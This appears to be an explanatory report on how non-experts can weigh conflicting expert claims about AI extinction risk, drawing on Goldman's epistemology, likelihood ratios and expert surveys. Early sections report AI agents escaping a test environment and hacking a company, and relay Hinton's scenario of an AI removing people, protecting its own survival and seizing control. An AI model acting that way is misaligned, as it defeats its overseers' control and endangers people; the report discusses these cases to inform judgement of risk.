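# How outsiders should weigh contrarian expert claims about AI risk

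## The outsider's problem and the dispute over AI risk

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Scientists who share the credit for the methods behind today's systems hold opposite views of the danger, and so do the heads of the companies that profit from those systems. Voters, legislators, journalists and investors still have to form a view, though most of them can't check the technical arguments. In this report, an outsider is someone who lacks the training to judge those arguments and doesn't trust their own opinion on them. How an outsider should weigh experts who contradict one another, especially experts whose views differ sharply from those of most colleagues, is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief.

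### The dispute in autumn 2026

Public alarm about AI rose sharply after July 2026. That month, OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In early September, a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in a post that people at Anthropic and OpenAI "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

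Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now runs his own company, AMI Labs, thinks the alarm is baseless. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about AI's risks. He told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Fortune's headline applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but it described his view of the summer's rogue-agent incidents, which he blames on leaky and badly designed test environments.

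LeCun gave more of his reasoning at an event in Seoul on 12 October, which 박 (2026) covered for the Korean site iNews24 in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He argued that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many areas at once, so no superhuman system will appear overnight, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. He has held this view for years. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quoted him calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

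Hinton worries about subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself to reach the goal its users set. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, relayed his example of an AI asked to cut carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A very intelligent one would see that nobody meant that, but it might still protect its own survival to finish the job, and might take control from humans because control would help it get things done.

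Bengio is just as alarmed but more hopeful about a remedy. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September, he called the dangers "real and imminent", naming catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. He also called the future "uncertain and debated", and said he was confident that people can build AI that stays under their control. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) had reported in January that his research had improved his outlook "by a big margin".

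Some of the people who build the systems share the fear. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected video statements from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In one, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave his own estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction as 10% or more. In another, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said it was "anybody's guess" whether the result would be a cure for cancer, the loss of every job or "maybe all dead". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September urging the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed, as The Jerusalem Post noted. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further than any of them. He said in a story that ran on The Public's Radio that time is running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

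At the opposite extreme, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, as quoted by Hong (2026) in *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*.

Other critics object mainly to the focus on catastrophe. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, interviewed in Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), sees the companies' talk of catastrophe as a ploy for regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. She argues that existing law could already hold those firms liable. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, grants that AI does harm now and carries many real risks, but argues that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence"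 is a science-fiction term that is harmless in idle talk but very harmful as the dominant topic. This camp isn't new either. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) had already distinguished people who feared far-off dangers from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes were doing at the time.

Not all of these positions conflict. Marcus rejects a scenario of extinction by 2030, while Nanda's figure has no date, so a person could consistently accept both. But LeCun disagrees with both Hinton and Bengio, and he and Bengio disagree even about what happened in July. LeCun says the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", while Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had acted "against instructions". Both men have the same prize for work in the same field, and an outsider has to decide how much to believe each.

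### Two experts and a novice

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) defined this predicament precisely in *Experts* and called it the novice/2-experts problem. A novice hears two putative experts make incompatible claims and wants to know whether trusting one more than the other can be justified. Goldman assumes that the novice lacks the time, money or ability to learn the subject before having to make a judgment. The experts are "putative" because the novice cannot be sure that either of them really is an expert.

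Goldman defines experts as people who have many more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, meet some minimum standard, and can use what they know to answer new questions. A person can have a reputation for expertise without meeting this definition. Goldman also separates the main questions of a domain from knowledge of the evidence and of what prominent researchers make of it. Someone who knows the evidence thoroughly but is largely wrong on the main question is an expert only in a weak sense. Hinton and LeCun both plainly know the state of deep learning, but at most one of them can be largely right about whether AI threatens humanity.

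Some philosophers hold that when a speaker says something, the listener has some reason to believe it, even without evidence that the speaker is reliable. Even if this is true of ordinary conversation, it doesn't help the outsider here, because it gives them some reason to trust both LeCun and Hinton, and they can't believe both.

Scientists can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's statements with their own opinions on the subject, or by relying on other scientists they have already tested that way. Outsiders can't do this because they either have no opinions on the subject or have too little confidence in them to judge experts by them. An outsider who trusts LeCun because the idea of a hostile machine seems silly, or Hinton because it seems frightening, is relying on a hunch, even if they attribute the conclusion to an expert. But outsiders can still assess experts indirectly.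 Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is.

A statement is esoteric if it belongs to the experts' domain and outsiders can't establish whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Some esoteric statements are hard to understand because of their vocabulary, but many are easy to understand and still impossible for an outsider to check. An example is "AI may derive subgoals that lead it to remove people."

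An esoteric statement can become exoteric with time. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. People in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to look up and check. A claim that AI will kill everyone by 2030 can become exoteric in this way only if it is false, because nobody would be left to check it if it were true.

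Most expert arguments mix the two kinds of statement. It is now public knowledge that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether the hack is evidence that AI systems generally tend to slip out of control, or only evidence of careless engineering. Goldman points out that novices are badly placed to judge how strongly a fact supports a conclusion, even when they know the fact.

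Goldman therefore separates two ways in which an argument can justify a listener's belief. In direct justification, the listener has good reason to accept the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. Outsiders mostly can't do this when the premises are esoteric. In indirect justification, the listener judges the arguer. The listener infers how much an expert is likely to know from how she handles the dispute, such as whether she can answer her rival's points, and then infers how likely she is to be right. Either inference can fail, since a polished debater may know less than a clumsy one and a knowledgeable person may still be mistaken, but an outsider can make both without becoming an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think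 the expert has good ones.

Goldman lists five sources from which such reasons might come, and doesn't claim that the list is complete:

- The arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's.
- Agreement from additional experts on one side or the other.
- Appraisals of the rivals' competence by other experts, including those that stand behind degrees and other formal credentials.
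- Evidence of interests or biases that might distort what an expert says on the question.
- The experts' track records, meaning how often they were right about earlier questions that outsiders can now check.

### Weighing evidence by odds

Any of these sources can point one way or the other, and they differ in strength, so an outsider needs a common measure. Goldman uses the likelihood ratio. Take a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E. The ratio is the probability of finding E if H is true, divided by the probability of finding E if H is false:

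likelihood ratio = P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

A ratio above 1 favours H, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the evidence is worthless for the purpose. To update a belief, state it as odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

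Suppose a smoke alarm goes off while someone is cooking dinner nearby. Say that, among evenings when someone cooks, there is one with a fire for every 600 without, and that the alarm sounds in 90% of fires but is also set off by burnt toast and steam on 3% of evenings without a fire. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.03 = 30, so the alarm raises the odds of a fire from 1:600 to 30:600, or 1:20. That is a probability of just under 5%, so there is still probably no fire. If the cook then smells burning plastic, and that smell is ten times as probable with a fire as without one even after allowing for the alarm, the odds rise to 10:20 and the probability to one in three.

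The alarm's silence is also evidence. The alarm stays quiet in 10% of fires and on 97% of evenings without one. The ratio is about 0.1, so an evening without an alarm lowers the odds of a fire to roughly a tenth of what they were.

An expert's statement works like the alarm. Its weight as evidence depends on how much more likely the expert would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. If Hinton would warn of extinction whether or not the danger were real, his warning has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. The same applies to LeCun's reassurance if he would call the danger science fiction in either case. Outsiders can't measure these probabilities directly, but Goldman's five sources help them make an estimate. Taken literally, Huang's 0% means odds of zero. Under the formula, zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero, so no evidence could change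 the mind of someone who truly held that belief.

### Two ways to be wrong

An outsider who has to act on a claim about AI risk can err by believing a false alarm or by dismissing a true one. Trusting a false reassurance is the same mistake as dismissing a true alarm, so the outsider can make either mistake whether the claim is alarming or reassuring.

People on each side of the dispute tend to describe the harm from only one kind of mistake. LeCun told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone are being "incredibly destructive" and have terrified the public. Jordan says such warnings also damage technological development and young people's outlook. Bengio and Hinton are concerned about dismissing a real danger, and if that danger is extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

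An outsider can make two mistakes about a warning: believing a false one or dismissing a true one. Only better evidence reduces both mistakes. With the same evidence, an outsider can make one rarer only by making the other more common. For example, someone who demands overwhelming proof before heeding any warning will fall for few false alarms but miss more true ones.

How much proof to demand depends on how drastic the response would be. At odds of 1 to 20, the cook should go and look in the kitchen, which takes half a minute, but probably shouldn't flood it with a hose. Proposals about AI differ in the same way. Hinton, in Ma's account, wants independent evaluators to test models and compares good regulation to a steering wheel, while some people in the report on The Public's Radio want to halt development. An outsider could think extinction unlikely and still favour testing, but would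 need much more confidence in the danger to favour a halt.

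## What makes a claim about AI risk contrarian

Before deciding what an unusual opinion is worth, an outsider has to establish that it is unusual. News coverage is a poor guide. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues point out in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, which tends to highlight extreme promises and threats.

A contrarian claim comes from a credentialed or recognised expert and differs greatly, in content or in confidence, from the views of a particular group of experts, called the reference community. The label has no meaning unless that community is named. An alarmed claim puts the risk far above the middle of the community's views, and a dismissive claim puts it far below. These terms describe only the direction of the difference and don't imply that the claim is wrong.

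A claim about AI risk includes what will happen, by when, and under what conditions, but headlines tend to give only the probability. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman lists several insiders' estimates of the chance of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put it above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The percentages alone are not enough to rank these estimates, because the time periods and conditions differ. If Irving had a very long period in mind, his 50% could be less alarming than Hubinger's estimate of above 10%.

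Confidence is the probability that the speaker attaches to the content. Two people can both say that AI could kill everyone when one means a 1% chance and the other means 95%. When people give numbers, it is better to compare them as odds than as percentage points. Suppose the middle of a community is at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Someone who says 0.01% has odds about 1,100 times lower, and someone who says 99% has odds about 900 times higher, so a person starting from the community's view would need evidence of roughly equal strength to reach either position. In percentage points, the first is only about 10 away and the second is 89 away, which makes the first look much more moderate. There is no natural cut-off for how far from the community counts as "far", but a factor of a hundred is beyond the ordinary disagreement among people who are guessing, which is more like a factor of two or three.

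### Minorities, visitors, cranks and whistleblowers

People use "contrarian" loosely for several other kinds of speaker, and an outsider should treat each of them differently.

A minority view can still be common among experts. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts about the state of AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected the ability to develop the most advanced systems to stay with a few actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Few respondents took a position between these two, so somebody who split the difference would look moderate but agree with almost nobody. The middle position is therefore a useful reference point for judging whether a claim is contrarian only if experts actually hold it.

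Some people who make claims about AI risk are experts in a different subject. Klainerman's title raises the questions of whether AI is making mathematicians obsolete and whether it will kill everyone. As a mathematician, he can speak with authority about the former, but he is only a well-informed non-expert on the latter. His answer to that question might be right, but outsiders shouldn't count it as dissent from within the field.

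Someone is a crank because of how they work and their standing among other researchers. Cranks typically don't engage with the evidence or objections that specialists are working through, and specialists don't engage with cranks' work. A crank can even hold the majority opinion for absurd reasons. A contrarian expert has done work that colleagues rely on, even if those colleagues think the contrarian claim is badly mistaken. LeCun is the clearest case, since researchers who reject his view of the danger still build on his work.

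A whistleblower reports facts that other people don't have. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, and that he hears the same people express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three Anthropic researchers who went public that night, and one of them, Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon's post makes two claims. The first, that colleagues are privately afraid, reports something he was in a position to hear, so an outsider can weigh it as eyewitness testimony. The second, that AI could kill everyone, is a judgment about the future, and his having worked at Anthropic supports it much less directly. Hubinger's reply confirms that people inside the company hold this belief, but not that it is true.

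If Coxon's report is accurate, it also affects who counts as contrarian. An insider whose alarm looks extreme compared with the industry's public statements may be repeating in public what colleagues say privately.

### How the label changes with the community

Field (2025) used a survey to investigate the question in his title, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe). He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) answered. Most recipients had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also emailed about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and about a sixth worked in industry. Only 9%, or about ten people, were safety researchers.

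Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from safety research, and how much they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had drawn the statements from objections that researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews. He found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. LeCun could represent the first view and Hinton the second.

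The clusters are loose because Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation reached 0.25, a threshold low enough to allow many mixed opinions. For example, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. Those shares total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

The professional groups differed widely. On whether people overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. On whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. An engineer who says the danger is exaggerated therefore holds a common opinion at an ordinary technology company but would be a contrarian in a safety laboratory.

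Concern also rose with knowledge of safety research. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with its concepts, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, and it is the core of Hinton's warning. Unfamiliarity with the research may partly explain why some experts dismiss the risk, but the same pattern would appear if people who were already worried were more likely to read about the subject. Field's figures can't separate the two explanations. He also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, so each camp could point to gaps in the other's knowledge.

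The averages for safety researchers could easily be off because that group had about ten people, mostly from a single programme. When nine in ten people don't reply, those who do may be the ones with strong feelings about the topic.

The best current numbers for a broader community come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts for forecasts every month. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) says the panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario,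 AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster, a person with a measured record of very accurate forecasts, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%.

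These figures are for mass death. Extinction is a narrower event, so a panel member's figure for extinction from such a catastrophe can't be higher and is probably much lower. The figures also exclude a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. An overall figure would also need a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, posted when the panel began to publish, put the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 23% and of slow progress at 28%, but a reader objected that the summary had misreported the answers. The panel finished answering in June, a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

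### How opinion moved, and how far wording moves it

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. So even in 2023, a researcher who thought extinction possible but unlikely held a view near the middle of the profession.

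Expectations about timing were changing faster. In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060, and a year later that date had moved to 2047. It is hard to tell whether the estimated risk has also risen since 2023, because LEAP's forecasts come from a different group and concern a different event.

There is firmer evidence of a change in what AI researchers want done. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported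 a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Neither figure on its own shows how widespread these views are. The petition doesn't show how many people declined to sign, and "more than half" of a survey could mean most of the profession or most of a small, worried group that chose to reply. Without the sample size and response rate, an outsider should treat the survey result as a hint. Researchers may also favour a slowdown while thinking the risk is low, since a 2% chance of mass death would be reason enough for many people.

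A question's wording can change the answer. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the question's framing helps promote the idea it is meant to measure. O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, avoided probabilities and asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Their article for Responsible AI UK asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers that the survey "suggests not".

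That result is compatible with the 5% median, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, which they can already see. People answer an open question with whatever is uppermost in their minds, so they will leave out dangers they consider grave but unlikely. Asking for a percentage has the opposite fault, because people who have never thought about extinction will still write down a number.

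How organisers recruit respondents matters just as much. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question that AI Impacts had used. Their median answer was about 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the self-selected audience. Small changes to the question and more than two years of progress in AI probably contributed too. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that its organisers invited people partly because they already agreed with a set of ideas, gave them memos by central proponents of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the result as what leaders in AI safety think.

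Surveys of similar expert groups can produce different results. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. The comparable figure among the practitioners in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) was 33%. The public was much less favourable in both surveys, at 17% and 10% respectively, so a researcher who is pessimistic about AI may be closer to public opinion than to their colleagues' views.

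An outsider could ask a chatbot instead of weighing the experts' claims. When researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the answers centred on 10%, the figure in the study's title. But the researchers warn that these answers aren't independent judgments. They probably reflect the models' training data, which includes the published polls, and the developers' choices.

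### Who is an expert on AI risk?

Choosing a reference community means deciding whose opinion ought to count. The people who build the models have an obvious claim because they know what the systems can do, often months before anyone else. But the danger also depends on how governments, companies and criminals behave, and skill at training a model doesn't help predict that. Field's results also suggest that many builders are barely familiar with the arguments they accept or reject. Builders disagree among themselves, too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The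 companies' staff may have better foresight because they work with the newest systems, or they may have absorbed their employers' view of the future.

Safety researchers have studied AI risk directly and know the arguments better than anyone else, but they are a self-selected reference community. People rarely devote a career to a danger they consider imaginary, so the researchers' agreement that the risk is serious partly reflects who joined the field. Agreement among people who had built careers on debunking AI risk would reflect the same kind of selection.

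Forecasters have practice assigning probabilities to uncertain events, but superforecasters' track records come mostly from short-range questions. Economists know how slowly new technologies have usually spread and how they affected work and wages, but those technologies stayed under human control. Security officials know about attacks and failures of control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, within a few years. They were also very confident that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) describes a survey that mixed such groups, with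 272 respondents from industry, academia, government and the community. They considered AI a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology.

There may also be no experts on AI catastrophe. Goldman's definition requires experts to have real knowledge of their domain, not just a reputation for it. Weather forecasters and surgeons acquire such knowledge by making judgments and soon finding out whether they were right. No one has ever found out whether a judgment about superhuman AI was right. Theory doesn't supply this knowledge either. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes when AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Answers about the risk range from 0% to 100% and shift with the wording of the question, as one would expect from clever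 people without a tested method.

This case is strong for the question as a whole but weaker for its parts. A prediction of catastrophe assumes that AI will become powerful enough to overwhelm people, that it will act against their interests, and that they will fail to stop it. Researchers can already test parts of each step by measuring how quickly models improve, checking whether an agent breaks out of its test environment, and watching how a company responds when one does. People who build AI probably know most about the first step, safety researchers about the second, and people who study governments and security about the third. But nobody has proven they can combine the steps into one overall probability.

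If most AI risk experts have no proven method, disagreeing with them is less of a fault than disagreeing with the majority would be in chemistry. But contrarians have no proven method either. The lack of tested knowledge is a reason to give probabilities well away from 0% and 100%, so it counts most against the experts who are most certain, whichever side they are on.

### Near-certain doom and zero risk

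The best-known claim of near-certain doom comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book that everyone will die if anyone builds a superhuman AI with methods like today's. The first test is whether they are recognised experts, and the answer depends on the community. Yudkowsky has no degree, and most machine-learning academics don't use his ideas. But when Field wanted a term that only a specialist in AI safety would know, he picked "coherent extrapolated volition", which Yudkowsky coined for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. In Field's survey, 77% had never heard of the term or had only heard the name. Yudkowsky is a founding figure in AI safety but close to unknown among machine-learning academics. He counts as a contrarian rather than a crank because safety researchers take his work seriously enough to argue with it.

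LeCun is clearly an expert, but his claim doesn't include a number. Field reports that LeCun believes the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero, and that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Yampolskiy's figure can represent the view that doom is nearly certain, and 0.1% is a generous reading of "effectively zero". The table compares these two figures and the insiders' estimates with the closest LEAP medians.

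| Claim | Probability | Closest panel median | Odds compared with the panel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: extinction within ten years | over 10% | 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050, rapid progress | at least 2 to 11 times higher |
| Irving: extinction, no date | about 50% | 10% by 2100, rapid progress | 9 times higher |
| Williams: extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | 1% by 2030, rapid progress | about 230 times higher |
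| Yampolskiy: existential catastrophe, no date | 99% | 10% by 2100, rapid progress | about 890 times higher |
| LeCun: existential catastrophe, no date | 0.1% | 2% by 2100, slow progress | about 20 times lower |

The claim that doom is nearly certain is contrarian by a wide margin. The panel's estimates might have been somewhat closer to Yampolskiy's if it had considered a fully superhuman AI, which goes beyond the rapid scenario. But an expert who raised their estimate to 50% for that case would still be giving odds of doom about 100 times lower than his.

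LeCun's case is closer. The table uses the slow scenario for him because he expects gradual progress. In the rapid scenario, his estimate would be about 110 times lower than the panel's. The panel also estimated the odds of a catastrophe broader than extinction, so the comparison makes him look more extreme than he is and the alarmed insiders look less extreme than they are. If the panel thought that only one such catastrophe in ten would kill everyone, its figure for extinction in the slow scenario would be 0.2%, and LeCun's 0.1% would be ordinary disagreement. Whether a claim is contrarian also depends on its time frame. An expert who says that AI won't wipe out humanity by 2030 is not a contrarian, since the panel put even the broader catastrophe at 0.08% by then if progress is slow.

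The 2023 question about extinction or permanent disempowerment better matches what LeCun denies. The median answer was 5%. LeCun's odds are about 50 times lower than the median odds and Yampolskiy's are about 1,900 times higher, so both are contrarians among AI researchers.

Far more researchers share these experts' reasons than share their confidence. In Field's survey, 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced systems. Many researchers worry about catastrophe, and many doubt it, without being as confident as these experts.

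## How much agreement among experts is worth

Goldman argues that outsiders can go badly wrong by counting how many experts support a claim, because some experts may only be repeating what others believe. The case for counting is that if every expert is right more often than chance, each extra supporter should make the claim more credible. The philosophers Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner built a model on this idea in 1981, in which everyone whose opinion is better than a random guess pulls the listener some way towards it. But if a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone, even though each is right exactly as often as he is. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four are repeating the same story without checking it.

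### Why a mere follower adds nothing

Goldman proves the point with the likelihood ratio. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The ratio for their two beliefs together is:

P(X and Y believe H | H) / P(X and Y believe H | not H)

By the rules of probability, this equals X's own ratio multiplied by a ratio for Y that takes X's belief as given:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)]

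If Y follows X blindly, Y is certain to believe H once X does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in Y's ratio are then 1, so the ratio is 1, and multiplying X's ratio by it changes nothing. Goldman extends the proof to followers who don't always believe what X believes. If Y follows X 80% of the time, and that figure is the same whether H is true or false, Y's ratio is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X.

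A second expert's agreement adds weight to a first expert's claim only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. The second expert is then at least partly conditionally independent of the first. The two are fully conditionally independent if the truth of the matter is the only thing that links their opinions. Such experts can still agree often. The philosopher Zach Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time.

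Suppose expert X would believe hypothesis H with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, a ratio of 4. An outsider who gave H a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, would move to odds of 4 to 9, or about 31%, after learning that X believes it. The table shows the outsider's probability after also learning that a second expert, Y, agrees with X.

| Second expert | Chance of agreeing if X is right | Chance of agreeing if X is wrong | Combined ratio | Outsider's new probability |
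|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent, same quality as X | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 64% |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | 40% |
| Mere follower | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | 31% |

The independent expert would catch 80% of X's mistakes, and the partly independent one 40%. The follower would reject 10% of X's opinions, but would be no more likely to reject a wrong opinion than a correct one.

Goldman describes two ways for Y to be at least partly independent. Y might reach the belief without going through X, such as by running a separate experiment. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections that X had missed, and agree only after answering them. Barnett suggests distinguishing this second kind of agreement from mere following by asking whether X could have persuaded Y with a bad argument. The answer may be yes if X is charismatic and Y is easily impressed, in which case Y's agreement is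 worth little.

People's opinions can also be dependent even if they have never met. In one of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time, and none of them misapplies it. One person judges from head movements instead, also with 90% accuracy. When she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an outsider should think the two answers equally likely. Everyone who relies on the strut will be wrong about the same chickens, so their millions of opinions count as one. In a milder case, students whose teacher explains some topics badly tend to get the same exam questions wrong, even if nobody copies.

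The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that outsiders could treat experts as independent unless they had evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same person or group.

### Followers who are good judges of experts

In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (2007) argues that dependent opinions are not always worthless and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that Coady objects to Goldman treating the probabilities as fixed. The probabilities measure how strongly an outsider should believe something given the available evidence, and a follower's choice of leader can add to that evidence. For example, people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at predicting the weather but good at telling which meteorologists are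 reliable.

Coady later applied this idea, which he calls meta-expertise, to climate change. He argues that even if most climate scientists had taken their belief in human-caused warming from a few colleagues, they would still know enough to tell good climate researchers from bad ones, so their choice of whom to believe would give outsiders a reason to share that belief. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive.

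Coady is right about such followers, but Goldman's algebra survives. Return to X, and suppose the outsider isn't sure how good she is. There is a 75% chance that she is excellent, believing H with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. There is a 25% chance that she is worthless, with a probability of 0.5 either way. On average this gives the same 0.8 and 0.2 as before. Y knows nothing about H but can judge experts, and would follow X with probability 0.8 if she were excellent and 0.2 if she were worthless. The combined ratio is:

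(0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.565 / 0.085 ≈ 6.6

Y has raised the ratio from 4 to 6.6 without looking at any evidence about H. This doesn't contradict the proof, because Y isn't a non-discriminating reflector. X is more likely to be excellent if she is right, so Y is more likely to follow her when she is right.

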